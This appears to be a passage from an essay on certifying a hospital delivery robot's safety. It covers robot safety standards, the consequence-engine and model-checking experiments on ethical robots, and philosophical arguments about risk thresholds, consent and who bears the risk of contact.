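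Learned software widens the gap. Suppose a neural network that detects people misses one in 10,000. If the robot encounters 20 people per five-minute mission, it meets 240 an hour, and the network misses an average of 0.024 people an hour, which is 24,000 times the PL d limit. Most misses would not lead to contact. The hardware calculation would not count any of them, because no component has broken. Carmakers have a separate standard, ISO 21448, for systems that are dangerous although nothing in them has failed, as in the Tempe crash.

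The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, gives required levels for individual safety functions, whereas the previous edition required PL d by default. It also includes rules from an earlier specification, ISO/TS 15066, for robots that share a workspace with people. One of these rules allows contact but limits its force, based on the force at which volunteers began to feel pain. The limit for the chest is 140 N if the robot presses or clamps it and 280 N for a brief impact. The limit for the face is 65 N under steady pressure, and the specification permits no impact there.

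The specification's simple model of an impact treats the body part as a mass on a spring. The peak force is

F = v√(μk), where 1/μ = 1/m₁ + 1/m₂.

Here v is the impact speed, k is the stiffness of the body part, and m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the body part and the robot. The specification gives the chest a mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25,000 N/m. If the delivery robot has a mass of 100 kg, μ is about 28.6 kg and an impact at 1 m/s produces about 845 N, three times the limit. To stay within the limit, the robot would have to travel at no more than about 0.33 m/s. Such a limit is useful where passive safety fails, because it bounds the harm instead of the number of contacts. But it is based on data from healthy adult volunteers, and a frail patient may fall at a force that a factory worker would barely notice.

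ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, so strictly it does not apply to the delivery robot. Engineers would look instead to ISO 3691-4, for driverless trucks, and ISO 13482, for personal care robots. The hospital should ask the manufacturer which of these it applied and to which functions.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation of 2023, which is due to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, sets no failure rate. It requires manufacturers to assess and reduce the risks of their machines, including risks from behaviour that changes as a machine learns. If a safety function depends on a machine-learning system whose behaviour evolves, an outside body must assess it before sale. Manufacturers must also make it possible to record data on such software's safety-related decisions and to keep the data for a year. After a contact in the corridor, investigators could use the data to check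 whether the robot had detected the person, which they cannot learn from a hardware failure rate.

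## Robots given ethical rules: proofs and experiments

A hospital might want its delivery robot to block the way of a confused patient who is walking towards an open stairwell, as well as avoid hitting people. Roboticists have built small robots that follow explicit rules for protecting people. They have proved that a decision program picks the option its rule ranks highest, given the information it receives. In laboratory experiments, such robots have prevented a simulated harm when the researchers supplied most of that information. Nobody has yet shown how often one would succeed on a hospital ward.

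### The consequence engine

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, describe a robot that predicts the effects of its actions before it chooses one. They call the component that makes the predictions a *consequence engine*. It runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller and repeats four steps every half-second:

1. It takes the current positions and headings of the robot and anyone nearby.
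2. It simulates each action the robot could take next, together with the other party's movements.
3. It gives each predicted outcome one harm score for the robot and another for the person. In the paper's example, 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means a fall into a hole.
4. It applies an ethical rule to the scores and tells the controller which actions to prefer.

Under the rule, if the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it takes the action that is least harmful to the person. In the paper's example, a robot and a person are both heading for a hole:

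| Robot's action | Harm to robot | Harm to person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The person falls |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | They collide before the person reaches the hole |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls |

Only the third action lowers the person's score, so the rule selects it, although two other actions would be safer for the robot. Winfield and colleagues compare this with the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure people or, by doing nothing, to let them come to harm. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* supports the modest claim that the robot can take account of one kind of moral consideration, the consequences of its actions, and Winfield and colleagues do not claim that an ethicist would call the robot ethical.

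The rule would conflict with the delivery robot's passive safety. If the robot steered into a patient to keep them away from a stairwell, it would be moving when it touched the patient. A hospital that wanted both would have to decide which takes priority, and the passive-safety theorem would no longer cover cases where the rule overrode passive safety.

### Trials with one stand-in and with two

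The researchers tested the engine on small wheeled robots called e-pucks. One e-puck used the engine, and others stood in for people. The stand-ins drove straight ahead and turned away from obstacles they sensed by infrared, but they could not detect the hole, which was a virtual 60 cm square in a 2.2 m by 1.8 m arena.

The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so in each half-second cycle it could simulate 300 seconds of movement, enough to test about 30 actions, each for ten seconds ahead. In ten seconds a stand-in could travel 0.7 m and the ethical robot up to 1 m.

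With no stand-in, the robot reached its goal and avoided the hole every time. With one stand-in, the robot left its route and drove towards the stand-in, whose own obstacle avoidance turned it away from the hole. This worked in every run, but the paper does not give the number of runs, so the result cannot be used to bound the probability of failure.

The researchers then added a second stand-in at the same distance from the hole. Winfield (2014), in *On internal models, part 2*, gives the results of the 33 runs:

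| Stand-ins kept out of the hole | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 9% |
| One | 16 | 48% |
| Neither | 14 | 42% |

In the 14 failures, the robot had time to rescue one stand-in. Videos showed that it sometimes set off towards one, turned towards the other almost at once, and reached neither in time. In every cycle, the engine chooses again from the current positions, without considering its previous choice. This helps to correct prediction errors, since the stand-ins do not drive perfectly straight, but it also allows the robot to abandon a rescue. The successful rescues depended on chance differences in the stand-ins' starting times and positions, which put one of them in danger first.

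Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out a rule for choosing between the stand-ins because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. This is a good reason for engineers not to decide whose life matters more, but a weaker reason to omit a rule that the robot should finish a rescue once it has started, since that rule need not rank one person above another. It would probably have saved one of the stand-ins in many of the 14 failed runs.

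The researchers arranged the runs to create a dilemma, so the 42% is not a general failure rate for robots with ethical rules. Even for that arrangement, the 33 runs give a 95% confidence interval of about 25% to 61% for the true rate.

The robot's task was also easier than it would be in a hospital. An external camera system tracked the e-pucks, a laptop ran the simulations, and the robot's software already contained the position of the hole. The rescues depended on the stand-ins turning away from obstacles, whereas a confused patient might walk round the delivery robot and carry on towards the stairs.

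### The 2015 verification

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), Dennis, Fisher and Winfield investigated whether software could prove that a consequence engine follows its rule. They used *model checking*, in which one program explores every possible execution of another and reports any that breaks a stated property.

Their model checker works on Java programs, so they wrote a new version of the engine. The new version first keeps the actions with the lowest total harm score for people, then narrows those to the actions with the lowest score for the robot. The e-puck's program had combined danger, progress towards the goal and distance from the stand-ins into one weighted score. The proofs therefore cover a different program from the one used in the 2014 trials.

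The researchers also replaced the arena with a grid of five squares by five, with a hole in the centre. The robot and two people start along one side. At each step the robot can move to any square, and each person has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The model checker established two properties:

- The robot always reaches its goal.
- If the robot has recorded that a person is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it never records that this person has fallen into the hole.

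Dennis and colleagues could not prove that nobody ever falls, because the hole sometimes lies between the robot and the person who needs help.

The second property is also weaker than it looks. If both people were in danger and the robot had a safe path to each, it would have to leave one at risk, and the property could fail. This never happened in the model because the robot always began by moving to the same far corner, so the hole blocked its path to the second person whenever both people moved towards the hole together. The researchers acknowledge that choosing the robot's first move differently would have changed the result.

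The researchers then exported the model to PRISM, a program that calculates probabilities. In the model the first person never falls, and the second falls with probability 0.71875. The modelled robot therefore always saves at least one person and saves both about 28% of the time. In 58% of runs the e-pucks saved at least one stand-in, and in 9% they saved both. The calculated probability is exact, but it does not predict what the e-pucks would do, because it depends on a 50% chance that the researchers chose and on a robot that can cross the whole arena in one step.

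The most general result came from checking the engine without the grid. The researchers gave it four abstract actions, each with any combination of four predicted outcomes: the person falls in the hole, the person is in a collision, the robot falls in the hole, and the robot is in a collision. This gives 2¹⁶, or 65,536, cases. In every case, if the engine selected an action that would put the person in the hole, all the other actions would too. If it selected an action that would put the robot in the hole, every other action would put the robot or the person in the hole or involve the person in a collision.

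This check assumed that each action causes at most one person to fall and one person to be bumped, but the engine is meant to add up the scores when several people are present. With the example scores, bumping into three people counts as 12 and letting one person fall counts as 10, so the engine would let the person fall. Raising the score for falls would only increase the number of bumps needed to outweigh a fall. The theorem is correct for the cases checked, but a hospital could easily read it as a promise that the engine always puts preventing falls first.

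The verification also leaves out sensing, continuous motion and the accuracy of the simulator that predicts outcomes. The engine considers only one action at a time, so it may choose one that leaves only bad options afterwards. A robot that switches between two people, as in the 2014 trials, may choose an action with the lowest predicted harm in every half-second cycle and still rescue nobody.

### Verifying the program that runs on the robot

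Later work brought the verified program closer to the one running on the robot. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues wrote a decision module in Python and built a tool that translates it automatically for the model checker. They used the module to control a NAO, a small humanoid robot, while a second NAO stood in for a person. The module ranks options first by the person's distance from danger, then by obedience to a human command, and finally by the robot's own distance from danger.

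In demonstrations, the robot avoided a dangerous object when nobody needed help, but walked to it when the stand-in told it to. When the stand-in headed for the object, the robot intercepted the stand-in, even if this meant delaying a command. The robot misjudged travel times and sometimes reached the stand-in from the side, but it updated its plan about once a second and still stopped the stand-in. Bremner and colleagues report one representative run for each of five set-ups, at walking speeds of only 2 to 4 cm/s. These runs show that the module can work on a physical robot, but they give no useful bound on how often it fails.

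For a choice between two options, the model checker examined 1,192 states and verified each of three properties in less than a minute. With three options, the researchers stopped the check after a week. They completed it by adding assumptions about how the options compare. For example, they assumed that if option 1 is better than option 2 and option 2 is better than option 3, then option 1 is better than option 3. The check then covered 1,708,076 states and took about three days for each property.

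The researchers regard the three-option case as sufficient for their experiments, but in the rescue demonstrations the module chose among five options: two objects and three interception points. The module compares options in pairs, so the result probably extends to five under the same assumptions, but the model checker did not establish this.

### Choices and outcomes

All these proofs concern what a program chooses, given the information it has. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) argue in *Verifying Autonomous Systems* that this is the right thing to verify. They want proof that a decision program never chooses an option that, according to its stored beliefs, will lead to something bad.

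Their first reason is that nobody has a precise model of the real world, so nobody can prove what an action will cause. Their second is that people judge one another in a similar way. People regard someone as acting safely if that person considers the available information and competently makes the safest decision they can.

Fisher and colleagues give the example of a robot that searches for survivors after an earthquake. A model checker can prove that the robot never concludes it can leave an area unless it has recorded that it found a survivor or that the area is empty. If rubble hides a survivor from its sensors, the robot may leave that person behind, but they do not count this as an error in the decision program. If engineers separately show that the sensors detect every survivor and that the motors work, they can combine these results with the model checker's proof to show that the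 robot either finds the survivor or leaves an area that really is empty.

Checking choices can reveal serious mistakes. When the researchers tried to verify a satellite control program, they found that a message arriving at the wrong moment could make the satellite try to move to two places at once. The model checker checks every combination of inputs, including rare ones that testers might never try.

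The comparison with people is less convincing. A hospital judges a porter by their decisions and also expects them to see well enough to push a bed safely. Employers have a good idea of what most people can see, but a robot's detector may miss someone any porter would notice.

Jilk objects that this kind of verification covers a robot's intentions but not its actions. He imagines a robot with an inner component whose only outputs are "good" and "bad". Its developers can easily prove that the component always outputs "good", but the rest of the robot determines what the robot does. He accepts that the method of Fisher and colleagues is not as empty as this, but complains that it makes verification manageable by leaving out the hardest parts, which are how the robot interprets its sensor readings and carries out its choices.

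He gives the example of the rule "never kill a human", which a robot can apply only if it has a description of what counts as killing. A list of ways to kill can never be complete, and a general ban on causing death requires a definition of "cause", which is equally difficult. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), noting that programmers can implement a general ethical guideline only in a reduced form, preferably with one clear interpretation. Jilk adds that a robot may change its intentions while carrying them out, as the e-puck did when it switched between the two stand-ins.

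Jilk is right about what the proof covers, but his objection defeats only a guarantee that relies on the proof alone. Fisher and colleagues treat the accuracy of a robot's beliefs as a separate question that needs its own evidence. Once a proof has ruled out wrong choices, any remaining failure comes from a false or missing belief, a fault in carrying out the choice, or a badly written rule. Engineers can measure how often the first two happen and add the rates. The limits on checking arbitrary programs do not prevent such a proof, because the model checker examines one program with a finite set of inputs.

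This reply works only if people can check the robot's beliefs against the world. An engineer can use a tape measure to check "a person is within 1.38 m". Nobody can measure the error rate of "this action would harm the patient" until someone defines harm precisely enough for two observers to agree on it. The reply therefore works for the delivery robot's braking rule but not for a general instruction to do no harm.

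### A proved rule with an imperfect detector

Suppose that the delivery robot's decision program has one rule: if it has recorded a person within 1.38 m, it commands the brakes. A model checker proves that the program follows this rule for every combination of inputs. The program learns about people from a detector, and measurements on the ward show, at 95% confidence, that the detector misses at most 1 in 1,000 of the people who come within that distance. The engineers count a late detection as a miss. The hospital could then read three sentences about the robot:

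| Sentence | Status |
|---|---|
| Whenever the program has recorded a person within 1.38 m, it commands the brakes. | Exact |
| Under the measured conditions, the robot fails to command the brakes in time for at most 1 in 1,000 people who come within 1.38 m. | Bounded, at 95% confidence |
| The robot never drives at a person. | Unsupported |

The first sentence is exact because the proof covers every input to the program. But it describes only the software, and it depends on the model checker and the robot's computer working correctly.

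The second sentence combines the proof with the measurements. The robot can fail to command the brakes only if the detector misses the person or the program ignores a detection. The proof rules out an ignored detection, so the failure rate is no higher than the detector's miss rate. At 1,000 encounters a day, the bound allows an average of one missed person a day. The bound does not cover contacts, which would also require including the rate at which the brakes fail to slow the robot as the model assumes.

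The third sentence is unsupported because the detector can miss people. If it misses a patient, the robot may keep moving towards them at 1 m/s even though its program follows the rule. A stronger proof about the program would not help, but a better detector or a second sensor might.

Bremner and colleagues include an "ethical black box" in their design, which records the robot's inputs and choices. After a contact, investigators could use this log to tell whether the robot missed a detection or its brakes failed.

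Before switching on a rule that requires the robot to rescue people, the hospital would also need to know how often the robot falsely predicts danger. A false detection under the braking rule usually causes only a short delay, but a false prediction under a rescue rule could send the robot into the path of someone who was safe. Suppose that the robot has 1,000 encounters a day and wrongly predicts a fall in 1 in 1,000 of them, and that a patient really does walk towards an open stairwell once a year. The robot would attempt about 365 needless interceptions for each one that might prevent a fall, even though its decision program followed the proved rule every time.

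## What moral argument gains from a bounded guarantee

A hospital that relies on a bounded guarantee accepts that its delivery robot may sometimes hurt someone. At 50 missions a day, the illustrative failure bound of 1 in 1,000 per mission allows an average of about 18 contacts a year. Someone who believes a hospital robot must never harm anyone may reject any such figure, and the guarantee cannot show whether that person is right. But it specifies whom the robot may harm, how, how often and under which conditions, and people need those facts to argue about whether the risk is acceptable.

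### "Do no harm" when every action carries a risk

Medical ethics includes a principle of *nonmaleficence*, or "do no harm", and some ethicists argue that healthcare robots must follow it too. A nurse who gives a task to a robot still has professional duties to the patient. If the nurse could ignore whether the robot's work met those duties, anyone could escape a duty by delegating the work.

An engineer has to interpret the principle before using it. The same ethicists note that a robot vacuum cleaner hardly harms someone by bumping into their toe, whereas a cleaning robot that knocks away a walking frame may cause a serious injury. The principle does not forbid a surgeon's incision, even though it damages the patient's body. Designers therefore have to list the harms a robot could cause and decide which ones it must avoid. The delivery robot's guarantee does this crudely, by counting every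 contact while the robot is moving.

Even a complete list of harms does not settle how to treat an action that only might cause one. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, raises this problem for absolute prohibitions, which no good consequence can override. If any probability of harm above zero makes an action wrong, the robot must stay on its charging dock and the porters must stop using their trolleys. Huemer points out that such a rule would forbid nearly everything, since almost any action might, for example, break a promise the person has forgotten. If an action is wrong only when harm is certain, the rule would allow almost anything, including the hospital sending out a robot without brakes, because contact would be likely but not certain.

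The remaining option is to set a threshold t. An action is absolutely forbidden if its probability of harm is above t, and below t its benefits may justify it. The hospital could use the failure bound ε as the threshold and permit any mission with a contact probability of at most 1 in 1,000. It could use statistics to check whether the robot meets that figure, but not to justify choosing 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 2,000.

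Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, tries to derive a threshold from *stochastic dominance*, which rules out an option if another is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. In Tarsney's example, someone is unsure whether they promised to help a friend paint her house, and would rather watch a game. Keeping an absolute duty ranks above all other results, and breaking one ranks below them all. If the probability that they promised is p, painting has probability p of the best result, while going to the game has probability 1 − p of a merely pleasant result and probability p of the worst. Painting therefore dominates once p is at least 1 − p, so the threshold is 0.5.

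That figure is far too high for serious harms, though it is not arbitrary. A limit of one contact in every two missions would be useless to the hospital. Tarsney accepts that a judge should worry about a 49% chance of punishing an innocent person, and treats 0.5 as the loosest limit, which stricter principles could lower.

### Two permissible acts that are forbidden together

Jackson and Smith's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) raised a problem for thresholds of any size. In their example, as retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, two skiers are each about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a bystander with a rifle can stop each skier only by shooting them. The bystander's moral theory requires killing deliberate attackers to save others, but absolutely forbids killing people who are a threat by accident.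 The bystander cannot tell whether either skier knows about the avalanche.

Suppose the threshold is 5%, and each skier independently has a 4% chance of being innocent. The theory permits shooting either one. But the probability that at least one of them is innocent is

1 − (1 − 0.04)² = 2 × 0.04 − 0.04² = 7.84%,

so the theory forbids shooting both.

The same thing happens on the ward. If the threshold is 0.1% and each mission has a 0.08% chance of contact, one mission is permissible. Two missions have a combined chance of about 0.16%, and a day's fifty missions have a chance of about 3.9%.

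A defender of thresholds could judge each action separately and ignore the total. In reply, Jackson and Smith imagine a marksman who can kill both skiers with one bullet. That single action carries a 7.84% risk, so the theory would forbid it while permitting the same two killings with two bullets. Similarly, the theory would let a hospital manager send out two robots separately but not with a single command.

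Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied in 2008 that the threshold should apply to each person who might be wronged. Each skier has a 4% chance of being an innocent victim, so neither faces a risk above 5%, and the bystander may shoot both. This reply fits the view that prohibitions protect individuals. A patient can object to the risk that the robot imposes on them, but not to a total made up mostly of risks to other people.

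Huemer objects that the problem returns when several actions endanger the same person. The delivery robot's bound of 1 in 1,000 per mission, with 20 people met on each, is about 1 in 20,000 per encounter. A patient who stays for a month and meets the robot four times a day has about a 0.6% chance of contact. If the limit is 0.1% per person, each encounter is permissible on its own, but the month's encounters taken together are not.

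Huemer's other objection is that a limit on individual risk can favour harming many people. He imagines a soldier who can end a war in several ways, each of which would save far more lives than it took. The soldier must follow a rule that limits the risk to any innocent person to 10%. The rule forbids shooting the enemy leader's brother, because this carries a 10.1% chance of killing one innocent person. It permits letting a computer choose one of ten cities to destroy, which would certainly kill a million innocent people, because each inhabitant of the ten cities faces only a 10% risk.

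A hospital could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. If it limited the risk to 1% per patient, it would have to reject a plan that exposed one patient to a 1.05% risk and nobody else to any. Yet it could accept a plan that exposed 10,000 patients to a 0.9% risk each, even though the robot would probably touch about 90 of them. A limit on individual risk therefore needs to be combined with a limit on total harm.

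Tarsney's own answer to Jackson and Smith is to judge each choice separately, even when one movement carries out several choices. On this view, the marksman with one bullet still makes two choices, one about each skier. Tarsney admits that this has a counterintuitive result. If the marksman could only shoot both skiers or neither, there would be just one choice, and shooting both would be forbidden.

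He also describes a series of cases that challenges absolutism as a whole. If one person may run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others, presumably a thousand people may each do so in different places. The chance that at least one innocent person dies is then about 99.996%. It seems to make little moral difference whether one person instead takes all thousand risks over a lifetime, takes them at once, or presses a single button that imposes them all. But pressing that button is almost certain to kill an innocent person, so someone who permits it has come close to permitting certain killing.

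When a robot manufacturer sends one software update to 500 hospitals, its engineers make a single decision that affects hundreds of thousands of later encounters. The manufacturer therefore cannot treat each encounter as a separate choice, though a hospital manager might reasonably think only about tomorrow's missions.

### Rules without a fixed threshold

In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach proves that the trouble extends beyond simple probability thresholds to any absolute rule that judges an action by its own risks, without considering the alternatives. No such rule can do all four of these things: always give an answer, permit some risks, forbid others that fall short of certainty, and treat morally equivalent actions alike. Lee-Stronach argues that other absolutist theories can escape the problem. A rule might, for example, forbid any action that is more wrongful than the available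 alternatives. Such a rule would compare the delivery robot with a slower robot or a porter. It would still keep the robot on its dock unless failing to bring patients their medicine also counted as a wrong.

Huemer prefers to give up absolute prohibitions. If a harm that is sure to happen gives a reason of weight W against an action, a probability p of the same harm gives a reason of weight p × W. The risk from two missions counts about twice as heavily as the risk from one, and nothing changes suddenly from permitted to forbidden. This method can represent someone who would never knowingly kill an innocent person. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the value of saving lives never exceeds 100, however many people are saved, while killing an innocent person counts as −1,000. No number of lives saved then justifies an action that is sure to kill an innocent person,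 but a large enough number justifies a risk of just under 10% of killing one.

Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, rejects multiplying duties by probabilities. In his example, a driver considers a shortcut across farmland where children often play, and the children are too short to see from the cab. Tenenbaum argues that taking the shortcut to sell wheat is wrong, but that the driver should take it if the truck carries food to a famine and a strict harvest rule almost certainly keeps the children away. He agrees that the probabilities matter, but says this is because they change what the driver is doing, not because they reduce the weight of a duty.

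This view explains why recklessness is wrong even when nobody gets hurt. A hospital that sends out a robot with a scanner it knows is faulty endangers its patients, whatever happens that day. A bounded guarantee is relevant because it is evidence of what the hospital knew. But the hospital still has to decide what failure rate would make delivering medicines this way count as endangering patients, and Tenenbaum doesn't give one.

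### Choosing the failure bound

One way to choose ε is to compare the robot with the person it replaces. Suppose that porters with trolleys bump into someone on 1 in 500 deliveries, while the robot does so on 1 in 1,000. Over a year's 18,250 deliveries, the hospital should expect about 37 bumps from porters and 18 from the robot. Refusing the robot because it is imperfect would therefore lead to about 18 more bumps a year. The argument from delegation also supports this comparison, since it holds the robot to the standard that already applies to staff.

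However, the robot must replace the porters' deliveries. If the hospital doubles the number of deliveries because they have become cheap, it gets as many bumps as before. The injuries must also be comparable, and a 100 kg robot may hit harder than a porter who sees the patient and slows down. Being better than a porter is also a poor reason to stop improving the robot.

Safety engineers often deal with this last problem by using a standard that requires reducing the risk until the burden of any further reduction would far outweigh its benefit. This standard requires easy improvements even when the robot already meets its target. Suppose that slowing to 0.5 m/s over 20 m of each mission, near doorways, adds 20 seconds and prevents 9 contacts a year. The hospital loses about 101 hours of robot time a year, or 11 hours per contact prevented, which seems well worth it. Moving very slowly along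 every corridor might prevent one more contact but require several extra robots.

Somebody still has to decide how many hours of delay are justified to prevent one contact. The hospital's managers are badly placed to do so alone, because they pay for the delays but do not get hit. *Risk Ethics* makes a related criticism of maximising total expected benefit, which lets a large enough gain for one person justify any loss to another and does not distinguish between taking a risk oneself and imposing it on someone else.

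Asking for consent would respect that distinction. A visitor who reads a notice about the robot can perhaps stay away, but a patient who needs the toilet has to use the corridor. Yet if the hospital needed everyone's consent, any one person could stop the robot, and the same rule would let them stop the porters' trolleys.

In 2003 the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a replacement for universal consent. He starts from a person's right not to be exposed to risk, which others may override only if exposing her is part of "an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage". Road traffic is the strongest example, because drivers endanger one another but each also gains from being able to drive. A patient on the ward may similarly accept a small risk from the robot in return for getting medicines on time.

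The exchange is less fair for a night cleaner who meets the robot in the corridor many times each shift, receives no medicines from it and has no say in its speed. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, proposes finding such cases by identifying who is exposed to a risk, who benefits from it and who decides about it, then looking for troubling combinations of these roles. The hospital could give cleaners a vote on the robot's route or keep the robot off their corridor while they work. Hansson's criterion leaves open how much advantage is enough, and whether a benefit elsewhere in the hospital can make up for a risk in the corridor.

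### Before or after the accident

*Contractualists* hold that moral rules are those that nobody could reasonably reject. They disagree about whether to consider people's objections before anyone knows who will be hurt (*ex ante*) or after the harm has happened (*ex post*).

Suppose a patient stays for five days and meets the robot four times a day. At 1 in 20,000 per encounter, the chance of contact during the stay is about 1 in 1,000. If 1 contact in 100 breaks a bone, the patient's chance of a broken bone is about 1 in 100,000. Across 500 similar hospitals, the robots would make about 9,100 contacts a year and break a bone in about 91 people.

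Ex ante contractualists would ask whether a patient could reasonably refuse to accept a 1 in 100,000 risk in return for faster deliveries. Most patients probably could not, since people accept similar trade-offs for themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of someone who cycles to a shop instead of walking, which saves half an hour but may slightly increase the chance of a fatal accident. This approach can also explain why driving down a residential street is permissible.

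Ex post contractualists would consider the 91 people with broken bones. Contractualists usually refuse to add up many small benefits to outweigh one person's serious loss, and each of the 91 could object that nobody else gained more than a few minutes. This approach takes account of real victims, who get no comfort from having once faced favourable odds, but it would also let someone with a similar injury object to almost any useful activity, including driving an ambulance.

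The ex ante argument is persuasive when everyone faces roughly the same risk. It fails if some patients can tell beforehand that they are much more likely to be hurt.

### What an average conceals

The average chance of contact in this example is 0.1% per stay, but it could be made up as follows:

| Patients | Number | Chance of contact per stay | Expected contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a walking frame | 500 | 1.05% | 5.25 |
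| Without one | 9,500 | 0.05% | 4.75 |
| All | 10,000 | 0.10% | 10 |

Patients with walking frames face 21 times the risk of contact that other patients do. They make up 5% of patients but are involved in more than half of the contacts, perhaps because the scanner misclassifies the frames as furniture. They are also more likely to fall when touched, so their share of the injuries could be even larger.

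A trial that satisfies the overall bound may provide little evidence about patients who use walking frames. Three thousand patient stays without a contact support a bound of 0.1% at 95% confidence, but only about 150 of those stays would involve a walking frame, which supports a bound of just 2% for that group. A robot that touches 1.05% of patients with walking frames has about a 21% chance of touching none of the 150.

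With separate risk figures for patients with frames and for everyone else, the hospital can describe precisely a choice it would miss if it had only the average, though the figures don't settle that choice. Suppose the hospital can afford one improvement. A second scanner would halve the risk to patients with frames and prevent about 2.6 contacts per 10,000 stays. A better route planner would cut everyone else's risk by 60% and prevent about 2.9. The route planner would prevent more contacts, but patients with frames would face more than fifty times the risk of the others. Hansson's criterion favours the scanner, because the present system works much less well for one group.

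Strawn and Sokol (2023), in *Certifiable Safety Techniques in Mobile Robots*, argue that regulators must ask who defines safety and for whom. They observe that government "public safety" efforts have not made everyone safe, and warn that developers who define safety alone may also fail some people. They still recommend statistical guarantees as tools for certification and outside assessment. They report that the US Department of Defense similarly wants testing to predict accurately how an autonomous system will perform, without demanding perfection.

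Strawn and Sokol also note that risk regulation works best on quantifiable problems. Their example treats safety as a low chance of physical collision. A frightened patient who stops walking in the corridor may lose strength and recover more slowly, yet the count of contacts would improve because that patient no longer meets the robot. The hospital needs to ask patients about such effects as well as read the robot's records.

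### False precision and hidden choices

Critics of quantified safety object that a figure such as 1 in 1,000 looks more certain than it is. The confidence level accounts for chance variation in the sample, but not for a faulty contact sensor or a badly chosen test site. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* points out that experts have made mistakes before, and that for other people the possibility of another mistake may be a dominant part of the risk.

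The arithmetic supports this when the claimed rate is very low. Suppose engineers calculate a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, but there is a 1% chance that their analysis is wrong and the true rate is 1 in 100. The overall probability of failure is then

0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00011,

which is eleven times the engineers' figure. Nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that they are wrong. Nobody can measure that 1% accurately either, so the result is only a warning against trusting very small figures.

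Replacing the number with "very safe" would make the claim harder to prove wrong without removing the uncertainty. The hospital can instead ask how many missions the figure is based on, which assumptions nobody tested, and what happens if each of those assumptions fails.

A related objection is that the figures contain value choices that look technical. The walking-speed limit of 1.5 m/s, for example, leaves out running children, and a contact count gives a bruised shin the same weight as a broken hip. The confidence level also divides a burden between the manufacturer and patients, since raising it from 95% to 99% lowers patients' risk of a false bound but requires the manufacturer to pay for a longer trial.

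The objection is sound, but it applies at least as strongly to a promise that the robot is safe, which depends on similar but unstated choices. Patients can challenge the choices behind a written bound if the hospital publishes the conditions along with the headline figure. Ethicists who study healthcare robots argue that society should settle some of these trade-offs through democratic institutions. Engineers can calculate how a faster robot would affect the number of contacts, but that skill gives them no special authority to decide how many are acceptable.

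### Responsibility for harm that people foresaw

A known failure rate can also make harm seem permitted. If the hospital has approved a bound that allows 18 contacts a year, its managers may treat the first 18 as already accepted and investigate only the contacts after that.

Some absolutists would try to limit the hospital's responsibility with the *doctrine of double effect*, which distinguishes harm someone intends from harm they merely foresee. In the version Huemer discusses, intentionally harming an innocent person is always wrong, but causing harm as a side effect may be permissible. The hospital intends to deliver medicines and only foresees the contacts, so it does not break the absolute rule. But the same would be true of a hospital whose robot hit someone on every tenth mission, so the distinction does not show that the hospital has taken enough care.

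Huemer's discussion of criminal courts suggests a better way to think about foreseen harm. Any large system that punishes criminals will almost certainly punish some innocent people. Most people would not abolish the courts for this reason, but few would tell a wrongly convicted prisoner that the error rate was within target. Accepting a rate of error in advance does not cancel what people owe to each victim, so the courts should still release the prisoner, pay compensation and find out what went wrong.

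The hospital should therefore treat the bound as a maximum and still try to prevent the contacts it can. If the robot makes only ten contacts in a year but seven happen at the same doorway, the hospital has learned where someone is likely to be hurt next, and doing nothing would be negligent even though the total is well below the bound of 18.

A robot cannot meaningfully apologise or pay compensation, so responsibility for a contact falls on people, and the parts of the guarantee help to identify which people. If a manager let the robot run on a wet floor, which its operating conditions exclude, the manager has to answer for that. If the robot deviated from its model by more than the stated distance margin, the manufacturer has to explain its measurements.

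The hardest case is a contact that happens while every condition holds and everyone has done their job. The people who approved the bound knew such contacts would occur, so they have reason to compensate the victim without demanding proof of fault. The bound also lets the hospital budget for compensation, which it would have no reason to do if it believed its robot could never hurt anyone. If 1 mission in 1,000 ends in contact, 1 contact in 100 breaks a bone, and compensation for a broken bone is $50,000, the hospital needs to set aside an average of 50 cents per mission.
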